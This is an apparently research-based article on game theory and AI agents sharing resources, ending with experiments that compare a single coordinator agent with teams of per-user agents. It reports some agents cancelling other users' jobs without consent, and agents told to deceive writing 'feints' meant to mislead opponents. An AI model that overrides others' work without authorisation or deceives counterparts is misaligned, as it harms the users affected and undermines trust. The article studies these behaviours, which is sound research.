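Suppose the pool is worth 100 today and another 100 tomorrow, and the winner of a fight today keeps both. A has an 80% chance of winning today, but B will get an upgrade overnight that cuts A's chance to 20%. By fighting today, A can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150, and B can expect 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. Both would prefer a deal that gives A 100 today and 60 tomorrow and leaves B with 40. But tomorrow B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from a fight, so it would no longer settle for 40. A can therefore count on at most 30 tomorrow. Even if A gets all 100 today, its total of 130 is less than the 150 it can expect from fighting today.

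Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein relied on a similar worry to rule out deals between powerful AI systems. But a third party could solve the problem if it can hold property. For example, the deal would work if the platform set aside 60 of tomorrow's credits for A.

Fearon also considered disputes over indivisible things, but found them a less convincing explanation for war because the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. Two assistants trying to book the same restaurant table can't split it, but one could offer the other's user $20 to eat at nine instead, if its own user has authorised the expense.

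### More agents

Tewolde and colleagues also used a game in which each of three agents has one unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The pot grows by half and everyone gets an equal share. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5 units. But a contributor gets back only 0.5 of its own unit, so each agent does better by keeping its unit. With 30 agents and the same growth rate, a contributor would get back only 0.05.

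Larger groups can still cooperate if everyone stops contributing forever once anyone has cheated. The δ they need rises only from 0.5 with three agents to 0.63 with ten, and it never exceeds 2/3.

Mistakes matter more in larger groups. If each agent has a 1% chance of taking too much by accident in a given round, two agents will avoid accidents 98% of the time, but a hundred will do so only 37% of the time. Larger groups also make it harder to tell who took too much, and retaliating against everyone hurts the agents that held back. Even cooperative agents may overcrowd a resource because each has to guess how many others will use it, which economists call the El Farol problem.

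Having more agents can help when their cooperation would harm someone else. Sellers who want to keep prices high have the same trouble with errors and cheating, so having more sellers usually protects customers. More rivals can also discourage an attack, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argued.

### Communication

In experiments with people, talking affects how they play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In theory it should make no difference, because an agent can promise restraint and still gain more by grabbing.

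Ostrom, Gardner and Walker gave eight people tokens to divide between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource that paid less as people overused it. The group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and without communication people put in even more. When they could talk face to face between rounds, their joint earnings rose substantially. Nobody enforced the promises they made, and the participants saw only the group's total, so they could scold whoever had cheated without knowing who it was.

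It isn't clear how much of this would carry over to software. Ostrom points out that people use facial expressions and tone to judge whether to trust someone, and two agents exchanging text have neither. Some of the benefit may also have come from people's dislike of breaking a promise, which agents might not share.

Communication helps agents most when their goals are compatible, and less when one could gain a larger share by lying. It can also harm outsiders, such as buyers when sellers agree to charge a higher price.

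### Reading each other's code

Software can do something that people can't: it can show the other side the instructions that will determine its choice. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined two programmers deciding whether to open their disk space to each other. Each submits a program, and each program can read the other one before it acts. He proposed this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

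In the server example, cooperating means restraint and defecting means grabbing. If both owners submit the program, the texts match and each owner gets 3. If one owner switches to any other program, the texts differ, so the original program grabs and the owner who switched gets at most 1. Neither owner gains by switching, so restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

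He also proved more generally that players whose programs can read each other's code can sustain any outcome their strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as it would if the others did their best to hold its payoff down. For the server, that minimum is 1, so an agreement can be stable but unfair. For example, if A always restrains itself and B grabs 60% of the time, A averages 1.2 and B averages 4.2, but A still can't do better by submitting a different program.

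Comparing texts is also fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs defect. Agents from different developers would need to judge what each other's code does. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could do this with 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder for the models to judge.

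In a second experiment, agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote programs to play against each other and revised them after reading the opponent's previous version. When agents were told to deceive where it helped, they sometimes wrote *feints*, code that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. Newer models are probably better at reading code, but also at writing feints.

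Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated a population in which types of agent that earned more than average became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents could each last. In the Coin Game, players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour. Agents that simply maximised their own payoff replaced both other types in this game, so readable code did not make cooperation win in general. The researchers suggest that the results differed because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, while the Coin Game requires harder reasoning about space and time.

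In these tests, the agents could see exactly the code that would run. A real agent would also need proof that its counterpart is running the code it showed. If a language model makes the decisions directly, the "code" includes billions of numerical weights that nobody can read the way they read a program, so the owner would have to let a shorter, readable program make the final choice.

Readable commitments can also help sellers at their customers' expense. If every shop promises to match any competitor's price, a shop that cuts its price wins no customers from the others. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* cites work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller.

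### Enforcement and local rules

The server dilemma disappears if A and B sign a contract under which whoever grabs must pay 3 to the other. Grabbing alone then yields 5 − 3 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint. An agent that restrains itself while the other grabs receives 3, which is more than the 1 it would get by grabbing too. Any payment above 2 would be enough, as long as someone can detect violations and collect the money.

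A *mediator* can also solve this problem without payments. Each owner may let the mediator choose for its system. If both owners do, the mediator makes both systems hold back. If only one does, the mediator makes that owner's system grab. An owner that stays out in order to grab therefore gets 1 instead of 3.

Tewolde and colleagues compared these two methods with repetition and reputation. All four can in theory support cooperation among selfish agents, but contracts and mediation were the most effective with capable language models. The researchers also simulated a population in which models that earned more for themselves became more common. Cooperation increased under these mechanisms, so it didn't depend on unselfish agents surviving. But the experimenters supplied reliable enforcement, which two companies on an open network might not have.

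Weak enforcement can be worse than none. If inspectors check only one round in 16, the penalty for grabbing must exceed 32 to deter an agent that gains 2 by it. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis tested this inspection rate with villagers in Colombia, in a game about harvesting a forest. In some groups, members could talk to one another, while other groups faced an imposed limit and a fine for exceeding it. The groups under the imposed rule took more from the forest than those that could talk. Ostrom cites other studies in which outside rules displaced people's willingness to cooperate voluntarily. This effect might not apply to software, because a purely selfish agent would have no such willingness to lose, but rare inspections would still require large penalties.

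Rules that users make for themselves have worked better. In laboratory experiments by Ostrom and her colleagues, people who could pay to fine one another did it so often that the costs outweighed the benefits, and some took revenge for earlier fines. But groups that discussed the problem and chose to adopt their own system of fines earned 90% of the maximum possible, after subtracting the fines. The groups that made this choice may have been more willing to cooperate from the start.

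Outside the laboratory, Ostrom looked for features that long-lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked:

- It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
- The rules fit local conditions, and those who benefit more also pay more.
- Most users can take part in changing the rules.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start very low and increase for repeated violations.
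- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- The government recognises their right to make rules.
- Larger systems have several layers of organisation.

In a later review of more than 100 studies, about two-thirds supported this pattern. A comparison that eventually covered 229 irrigation systems in Nepal found that farmer-run systems generally performed better than government-run ones. An earlier analysis of some of these systems reached the same result after accounting for environmental differences. But nobody assigned the systems to farmers or the government at random, so farmers may have organised themselves where cooperation was already easier.

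A platform that shares computing credits among known companies could adopt most of these features. It could publish each member's usage and slow down members a little more each time they break a rule. An open network lacks the first feature, because anyone can add more agents. Strong local rules can also harm outsiders, for example by keeping new users away from a resource that could serve them.

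### Unequal power

Two sides of unequal strength can still reach a settlement. Suppose both sides of the dispute over 100 credits know that A has an 80% chance of winning. A expects 70 from fighting and B expects 10, so any split that gives A between 70 and 90 is better for both. A large, visible difference in strength may even help prevent a fight, since the sides are less likely to disagree about who would win. Ferber mentions the "law of the strongest" as a crude way to settle who gets a resource. The weaker side avoids the cost of fighting but gets little else.

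In the repeated dilemma, inequality makes retaliation less effective. Suppose A has a much faster connection and gets 2.5 instead of 1 when both systems grab. B's threat of permanent retaliation can then restrain A only if A's δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If A gets more than 3 when both grab, no such threat will work, because A prefers fighting over the server to sharing it. B would then need allies, a contract or a platform that limits A's use.

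A fight is more likely when the balance of strength is shifting and the sides can't commit to how they will split the resource later. In Fearon's account, the declining side has a reason to attack early, while the rising side should want peace until it is stronger. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as exceptions, since both were weak but rising and still went to war.

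AI agents can gain strength much faster than states because an owner can switch to a better model in an afternoon. An agent that expects its rival to upgrade has the same reason to act early as a state that is losing power relative to its rival. That reason mostly disappears if both owners can buy the same upgrade on the same day.

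## Theory: why the same rules can lead to different outcomes

A forecaster can know all the rules of a shared server and still not know how agents will use it. There are three possible reasons, and each requires a different remedy.

The forecaster may not know the starting conditions. Owners give their agents private instructions, and an agent's goals may not become clear until something it needs runs short. Disclosure would help if owners agreed to it.

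A difference in starting conditions that is too small to measure may change the outcome. Even with better data about today's agents, the outcome would be hard to predict because the rules can change along the way. Agents learn, owners rewrite instructions or switch models, and both may react to the forecast itself.

### One process with two endings

Suppose many agents with different owners can either join a shared scheduler or keep competing for server time. The scheduler prevents more clashes when more agents use it, so say joining is worth 4*x* to each agent, where *x* is the share of agents that join, while staying out is always worth 3. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

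An agent gets more by joining than by staying out when *x* is above 0.75. If everyone joins, each agent gets 4 and none gains by leaving. If nobody joins, each gets 3 and none gains by joining alone. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the agents will reach.

That depends on how the agents adjust. A common assumption is that a choice spreads in proportion to how much more it pays than the average. The average payoff is 4*x*² + 3(1 − *x*), so

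d*x*/d*t* = *x*[4*x* − 4*x*² − 3(1 − *x*)] = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*x* − 3).

The share falls towards zero if it starts below 0.75 and rises towards one if it starts above. After one unit of time, shares that start at 0.74 and 0.76 have moved only to about 0.73 and 0.77, but after eight units almost nobody has joined in the first case and almost everybody has in the second. In a group of 50 agents, 0.74 and 0.76 correspond to 37 and 38 joiners, so one owner's decision can settle the outcome for all 50.

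An outcome's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a process ends in that outcome. Here the basin for "nobody joins" runs from 0 up to 0.75, so it is three times as wide as the basin for the outcome with the higher payoff.

In a large population, a forecaster would have to poll about 7,200 randomly chosen agents, all answering honestly, to estimate a share near 75% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This precision matters only near the boundary, since starting shares of 30% and 31% lead to the same result.

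Owners or a platform could also move the boundary, for example by giving agents a bonus for joining. With a bonus of 1, joining gives a higher payoff than staying out once half the agents have joined, and the bonus can end when that share passes 75%. If no agent has joined yet, the first to join gets only the bonus, which would have to exceed 3 to make joining worthwhile.

### Early events that last

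A process has *path dependence* if early events determine which of several possible outcomes it reaches. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled competition between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He showed that chance events can lock an economy into one technology, even an inferior one, and that ordinary knowledge of supply and demand isn't enough to predict which one. *Path dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, uses railway gauges as an example. A gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its connecting lines use it.

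Agents' communication protocols could spread in the same way. Suppose owners choose between protocols A and B one at a time, in random order, and 60% of them prefer A. Each owner picks the one they prefer unless the other already has at least three more users. Once either protocol leads by three users, every later owner picks it.

Most owners prefer A, which wins 77% of the time, but B still wins the other 23%. On average, the choices of the first eight owners determine all later ones. Even an observer who knows the owners' preferences exactly can give only these odds beforehand, but can predict every later choice after seeing one protocol take a lead of three.

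Arthur found that standard taxes and subsidies can't easily undo such a lock-in. Expectations can make it worse, because an owner who expects B to win has a reason to choose B before it leads.

### Repetition allows many equilibria

The threat of retaliation can make restraint stable on a shared server, and it can support other arrangements too. In the earlier server example, a system that grabs alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose there is always a 90% chance of another round, and if either system departs from the arrangement, both grab from then on.

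| Arrangement | A's average payoff per round | B's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Both always restrain themselves | 3 | 3 |
| Both always grab | 1 | 1 |
| B grabs every second round, A never | 1.5 | 4 |
| A grabs every second round, B never | 4 | 1.5 |

All four are equilibria. A system that averages only 1.5 would still do worse by deviating, as long as the chance of another round is at least 84%.

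These are cases of the *folk theorem*. If players care enough about the future, a repeated game has an equilibrium for every set of average payoffs the game can produce, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it (1 in the server example).

Factors outside the theorem, such as an established custom or the instructions the first owners happened to write, must determine which of these equilibria occurs.

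### Whether random errors settle the matter

*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) and *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) offered a way to choose between equilibria by adding small random errors to the way players adjust. The errors occasionally push a population from one equilibrium into another, and some equilibria are much easier to leave than others. Wherever the population starts, as errors become rarer it spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium that is hardest to leave, which is called *stochastically stable*.

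In the scheduler example, suppose there are 50 agents. In each round, every agent makes the choice that would have given it a higher payoff in the previous round, except that 5% of the time it does the opposite by mistake. If all 50 have joined, 12 simultaneous mistakes leave 38 joiners, and everyone joins again in the next round. A thirteenth mistake leaves 37, and everyone stays out. Once nobody is joining, it takes 38 simultaneous mistakes to get everyone to join again. In the long run, mistakes therefore favour "nobody joins", even though that outcome has a lower payoff.

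The long run can be very long, though.

| Agents | Error rate | Mistakes that end joining | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 2 | 44 rounds |
| 5 | 1% | 2 | About 1,000 rounds |
| 50 | 5% | 13 | About 1.3 million rounds |
| 50 | 1% | 13 | About 400 trillion rounds |

At one round per second, 1.3 million rounds take 15 days and 400 trillion take about 13 million years. The long-run prediction becomes useful within minutes for a few error-prone agents, but for a large group of reliable agents, the starting point decides the outcome over any practical timescale.

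These waiting times also assume that agents err independently. If thirteen agents are copies of one model, a single confusing message could cause all thirteen mistakes at once. Errors could also favour joining if agents often joined by mistake but almost never left by mistake.

### Chaos in learning

The scheduler is sensitive only near one boundary. In some other processes, tiny initial differences keep growing from almost any starting point, a property called *sensitive dependence*. A process that follows fixed rules but is unpredictable because of this property is *chaotic*.

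Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, found chaos in simulated games of rock–paper–scissors. Each player gradually uses a move more often if it has done better than that player's average. They compare the game to two broadcasters competing for the same time slot, where viewers prefer sport to news, news to drama and drama to sport. If both show the same kind of programme, the one with the better version may still gain viewers from the other.

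When ties were worth nothing, the players' strategies changed in regular patterns. When a tie gave one player 0.25 at the other's expense, the starting strategies determined whether the changes were regular or chaotic. If one player started with 50% rock, 3% paper and 47% scissors, the result was chaos, but 50% rock, 4% paper and 46% scissors led to a regular path. Regular and chaotic paths were so finely interwoven that, for an arbitrary start, nobody could tell in advance which would follow.

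On the most chaotic path reported, where a tie was worth 0.5, small gaps between neighbouring paths doubled about every 11 units of time. At that rate, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend a forecast by only about 112 units.

Galla and Farmer (2011) asked in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* whether such cases are rare. They generated two-player games at random, with 50 possible moves for each player. After each round, a player updates the score of every move by reducing the old score by a fraction α and adding what the move would have earned. Players are more likely to choose moves with higher scores, and a second number, β, sets how much more likely. A large α means players forget quickly, and a large β means they react strongly to small differences in score.

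Strategies usually settled when one player's gain was close to the other's loss and the players forgot quickly. When the two players' payoffs were unrelated and their memories were long, the strategies usually cycled or became chaotic. Some moves almost disappeared for long periods and then became common again. Payoffs also changed in bursts with calm stretches between them, so a quiet month isn't good evidence that the system has settled.

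In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018), the researchers extended this to larger groups. With unrelated payoffs and very many possible moves, they calculated that learning by *p* players settles only if

α/β > √(e(*p* − 1)),

where e is about 2.718 and β is rescaled for the size of the game. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. In larger groups, then, players have to forget faster or react more weakly if their strategies are to settle. When players' payoffs tended to rise and fall together, long memories led to several possible resting points instead of chaos, and the start determined which one the players reached, much as in the scheduler example.

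Sanders and colleagues concluded that chaos may be the norm in complicated games with many players. Their evidence for large groups is mathematical, because they could simulate only two to five players. A game with ten players and ten moves each would require a hundred billion random payoffs. Real shared resources also have more structure than random games. On a server, for instance, an agent's payoff may depend only on the total load.

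Not all AI agents learn this way, either. A language model whose weights stay fixed doesn't update a score for each move, although it may adjust through notes it keeps or instructions its owner revises. These studies show that chaos doesn't require unusual rules, but they don't establish how often it occurs among deployed agents.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that agents following *uncoupled* rules are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium (the full name for an equilibrium as defined earlier). This limits an assumption economists often make, that agents will eventually find an equilibrium even if they make mistakes on the way. Under an uncoupled rule, an agent can respond to everyone's current strategy and to its own payoffs, but not to the payoffs of others. This describes separately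 managed agents well, because other agents' actions are much easier to observe than their reasons.

The theorem concerns rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time and use only current strategies. No uncoupled rule of this kind is guaranteed to reach equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one equilibrium.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's proofs uses three players who each have two actions. Each player wants to differ from the next one in a circle, and in equilibrium all of them choose each action half the time. Suppose player 1 drifts to choosing one action 52% of the time while the others stay at 50%. If one of player 3's payoffs were about 1.08 instead of 1, this would be the equilibrium, so a rule that always leads to equilibrium would have to leave player 1 at 52%. But player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so the rule must also leave it there in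 the original game. The same holds for the other two players. None of them corrects its own drift, and Hart and Mas-Colell use this to show that some small deviations from the equilibrium grow.

The proof doesn't assume that the players are selfish or clever, so better reasoning alone can't avoid its result. But some uncoupled rules work for special families of games, such as two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Others lead to a *correlated equilibrium*, in which players follow a shared signal because none gains by ignoring it, as drivers do at a traffic light.

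Randomness and a little memory also help. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a simple rule for games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. An agent plays its previous action again if everyone has just repeated theirs and its own is the best response to the others. Otherwise, it chooses at random. Agents that follow this rule are certain to reach such an equilibrium eventually, although remembering only one round isn't enough in general. The search can be slow. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 possible combinations. If only one is an equilibrium, the agents have to hit it twice in a row by chance, which takes roughly a million rounds.

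Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, also allowed rules in which players see each other's payoffs. They found a two-player game, with three moves per player, in which no continuous, deterministic rule without memory has exactly the equilibria as its long-run states. Long-run states here include any state the process could return to with arbitrarily small nudges. The equilibria of this game form a closed loop, while the space of all strategies has no hole in it. A continuous process can't draw that whole space onto a loop, so it must have long-run states outside the loop.

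The result depends on a numerical coincidence in the payoffs, so slightly different payoffs would break the loop. The researchers also proved a version for a wider range of games. It concerns approximate equilibria, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by switching, and it holds when that amount is at most about 0.09 on a payoff scale of 0 to 1. Neither version covers random rules or rules that use past rounds.

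The theorem of Milionis and colleagues excludes only a stronger kind of convergence, in which the process treats all the connected equilibria alike. They also describe it as showing that, in some games, every rule has starting points that never lead to equilibrium. That description is too broad because, as Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, a rule could pick one equilibrium and move directly to it from any starting point.

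Such a rule has little practical use, because agents would have to find the equilibrium before they could move toward it, and no known method finds equilibria quickly in all games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that always reaches equilibrium has steps that are too hard to compute, but have proved this only for certain kinds of rule.

These theorems mean that a forecaster can't predict behaviour from an equilibrium alone, and also needs to know how the agents adjust. They don't show that a particular group of agents will fail to settle.

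### Forecasts that change the result

A published forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a platform predicts that 80% of agents will join its scheduler. Agents that believe this expect a payoff of 3.2 from joining, compared with 3 from staying out, so they all join. If the platform had predicted 70%, they would have expected only 2.8 from joining, and all would have stayed out. Either forecast would be wrong because the agents acted on it.

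When a choice gets worse as more agents make it, publishing a forecast can make the forecast wrong. If a platform announces that its server will be quiet at three in the morning, every agent that can reschedule its work may move it to that hour, so the server becomes busy.

Learning agents can cause the same difficulty without a public forecast. Sato and colleagues note that if a player learns in a regular pattern, an opponent who can extrapolate the pattern will exploit it, which gives the player's owner a reason to change how it learns. They conjecture that learners that are sophisticated enough will either reach equilibrium or become chaotic, because any pattern an opponent could exploit would disappear. If so, more capable agents might be harder to forecast, even for someone who understands them well.

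### What remains predictable

In Arthur's *El Farol* problem, people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if less than, say, 60% of them go. Any prediction they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect the bar to be quiet and all stay home if they expect it to be crowded. But when people predict in different ways and change their methods over time, average attendance stays near 60%, although they never settle into a fixed pattern.

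Even people who choose at random can produce a predictable total. If 100 people each have a 60% chance of going, attendance will be between 50 and 70 on about 97% of evenings. Predictions of whether a particular person will go can be right at most 60% of the time.

Attendance is this steady only if people choose independently. If the 100 are instead ten groups of ten identical agents, and all the agents in a group always make the same choice, the typical deviation from 60 rises from about 5 to about 15. The average stays the same, but attendance falls outside 50 to 70 on about a third of evenings instead of 3%.

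The physicists Challet and Zhang turned El Farol into the *minority game* in *Emergence of cooperation and organization in an evolutionary game* (1997). An odd number of agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each agent has a few fixed tables that list a choice for every possible sequence of recent results, and it uses whichever table has done best so far.

With a memory of two rounds, there are four possible sequences and only 16 possible tables. If 101 agents have two tables each, there are more than 12 copies of each table on average, so many agents switch sides together and the swings are larger than if they had tossed coins. With very long memories, the agents behave much as if they were choosing at random. With memories of intermediate length, they split more evenly between the two sides than if they had tossed coins, even though no agent is trying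 to help the others.

Learning can become chaotic even when everyone would benefit from the same outcome, as Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025) showed in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*. Shared incentives can still make learning more predictable. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) found that in simple games the range of long-run behaviour tended to be large when players' incentives clashed and small when they matched.

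Their model has a large population choosing between two routes, each of which costs more as more agents use it. At equilibrium, a share *b* takes the first route and the costs are equal. If all agents learn alike, the share *x* on the first route changes after each round to

*x*′ = *x* / [*x* + (1 − *x*)e^(*a*(*x* − *b*))],

where *a* measures how strongly agents react to a difference in cost. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and half the agents start on the first route. With *a* = 5, the share goes from 50% to 27% and then 30%, where it stays. With *a* = 25, it goes from 50% to 0.7%, 91%, almost zero, 0.4% and 87%, because nearly everyone keeps rushing to whichever route has been cheaper.

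The average share still approaches 30%. In each round, the logarithm of the odds *x*/(1 − *x*) changes by −*a*(*x* − *b*), so over many rounds it changes by −*a* times the total deviation from *b*. The odds fall when the share is above *b* and rise when it is below, which keeps them within limits. The total deviation therefore stays within limits too, and the average deviation per round shrinks towards zero.

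Bielawski and colleagues proved this for agents with different starting points and learning speeds. If the two routes have different cost functions, the system becomes chaotic when all the agents learn fast enough, but average use of each route still approaches its equilibrium value. If all the agents learn slowly enough, the system settles, and their starting points determine which agents end up on which route.

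The number of agents also matters, because *a* is proportional to the size of the population. With *b* = 0.3, the equilibrium is stable only while *a* is below about 9.5. A platform that is stable at *a* = 5 would become unstable if its number of agents doubled, even if the new agents ran the same software as the old ones.

Agents can also waste a lot even when the average is correct. In the example with *a* = 25, the average share over the third to eighth rounds after the start is 30%, the same as at equilibrium, but the average cost per agent is about 84% higher because the agents keep crowding onto one route. An operator who knew only the average could estimate total demand, but not the capacity needed for the busiest round. The operator also could not tell who would bear the cost, because the average for each type of agent can differ from that of the whole population.

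## Experiments comparing one agent for everyone with one agent per user

Theory can show when separate agents might fail to share, but not how much real agents lose by working separately. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured that loss by giving the same requests to a single agent and to teams with one agent per user. Each setting was tested with up to five models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max.

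The experiments compared the single agent, called a *coordinator*, with two kinds of team, one whose agents could message each other and a silent one whose agents couldn't. The 77 scenarios fall into four environments.

| Environment | What the users share | Scenarios | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | An overnight budget for AI jobs | 25 | Value of the finished jobs, compared with the best possible plan |
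| Merge queue | Machines that test code before a release | 3 | Value of the changes that make the release |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | 24 | The urgent patient gets a slot in time, and whoever loses that slot gets another |
| Personal assistants | A group meal order or booking | 25 | The final order honours one user's particular request |

All the scenarios except the merge-queue ones make up a benchmark called MAMUBench. The users' requests compete but leave room for compromise, unlike the directly contradictory tasks in some other experiments.

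### A night on a shared token budget

In one scenario, four researchers want to run 92 jobs overnight on a shared cluster. The budget is 100 million output tokens, the units of text that a model writes.

| User | Jobs | Tokens wanted | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 test runs | 72 million | They are the evidence for Monday's launch decision |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
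| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as you need |
| Rosa | 1 build in two stages | 90 million | Friday is fine |

The users want 288 million tokens in total, so the capacity ratio, counted in tokens, is about 0.35. All the jobs start automatically within 25 minutes. At their planned speeds, they would together use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours. Each user's work needs about 15 hours, so if no agent intervenes, the tokens run out about a third of the way through and no user's work finishes.

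A sensible plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens, and stop the rest early. Under the scoring rules, five of Viktor's experiments are worth about 80% as much as all ten. The agents don't see the scoring rules and have to infer priorities from what the users say.

The coordinator gets all four requests in one message. In a team, Nadia's agent gets only Nadia's request. It can see everyone's jobs on a dashboard, but to learn how much they matter it has to ask. Averaged over the 25 scenarios (22 for Opus 5's communicating teams, because of technical errors), the two Claude models achieved these shares of the best possible value:

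| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| Communicating team | 30% | 12% |
| Silent team | 7% | 2% |

Letting the agents talk closed about 40% of the gap between a silent team and a coordinator for Opus 5, and about a third for Sonnet 5. The coordinator beat the communicating team in all 22 usable Opus 5 scenarios and in 18 to 22 of the 25 scenarios for each of the other models. The researchers had to assign a value to each job, but when they tried other values that kept the jobs in the same order of priority, the winners hardly changed.

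Agents in larger teams were less likely to participate. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever tried to change a job fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, so the average number of active agents per team fell from 2.6 to 1.6. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so size may not be the only reason. Their lower scores were associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

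Any agent on the cluster can cancel anyone's jobs. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, perhaps because somebody had at least cut something. The users who lost their jobs might not find that a good excuse. (Sonnet 5 judged whether there had been consent, and nobody checked its judgments against a person's.)

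### A leader or a ranking

Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. Some leads had sole control of the cluster and others could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. Leads told to rank jobs strictly by value per unit of resource also beat the coordinator with four and eight users, but not in the largest teams.

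This comparison favours the lead. It was told to commit to a plan within fifteen minutes, spend tokens where they did the most good and not aim for equal shares. The coordinator's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone", which an agent could easily take as a reason to spread the tokens thinly. A coordinator with the lead's instructions might have come out ahead again. Technical errors also removed 227 of the 500 runs in which a Sonnet 5 lead had sole control and was told to rank by value.

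The merge queue gives better evidence about what a lead contributes. Four users each want a bug fixed in a shared codebase before a release, and each fix has to pass tests on one or two shared machines. In the tightest scenario, the fixes need 130 minutes on a single machine and only 105 remain, so the best plan is to drop the least important fix.

Across the three scenarios, teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, compared with 92% and 93% for coordinators. Coordinators nearly always merged a more valuable fix before a less valuable one. Teams did so for only 19% to 49% of pairs of fixes, while a random order would do so for about half.

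In the tightest scenario, adding a lead with no further guidance lowered the Opus 5 team's result from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. When every Opus 5 agent received the release manager's order of priority and there was no lead, the team reached 97%. The Sonnet 5 team reached 67% with the order alone, and 95% when its agents were also told that the owner of the last fix should stand down. With that same extra instruction, the Opus 5 team reached 83%, lower than with the order alone. These tests had only four or five runs each, and the coordinator, which reached 79%, was never given the order.

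So the teams seem to have lacked an agreed ranking more than a leader. With a ranking, agents know how much the others' work matters, and they share one aim instead of having four separate ones. Because the ranking provides both, its success doesn't show which one the teams were missing.

### Facts held by different agents

The clinic scenarios come closer to separating the two, because Paliskara and colleagues ran each medical problem with the facts arranged in two ways. In one example, a 77-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin has just started an antibiotic that can interact with it, so he needs a blood test that day. In the *assembled* version, he explains all this himself. In the *scattered* version, he asks only to move next week's routine test, and his daughter mentions the antibiotic when she calls another agent about her inhaler.

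Each caller in a team has a separate agent, so each scenario has 17 to 52 agents. The calendar is full, so an agent that books an urgent patient has to reschedule someone's routine appointment.

| Model | Assembled: coordinator | Assembled: team | Scattered: coordinator | Scattered: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% | 71.1% | 84.6% | 70.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 85.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |
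| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% | 89.6% | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% | 82.5% | 76.3% | 67.9% |

For Sonnet 5 and both GPT models, the communicating team was at most 4 points behind the coordinator when the facts were assembled, and 15 to 36 points behind when they were scattered. Divided information therefore accounts for most of the gap for these teams. It accounts for much less of the gap for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, whose teams were about 8 to 14 points behind in both conditions.

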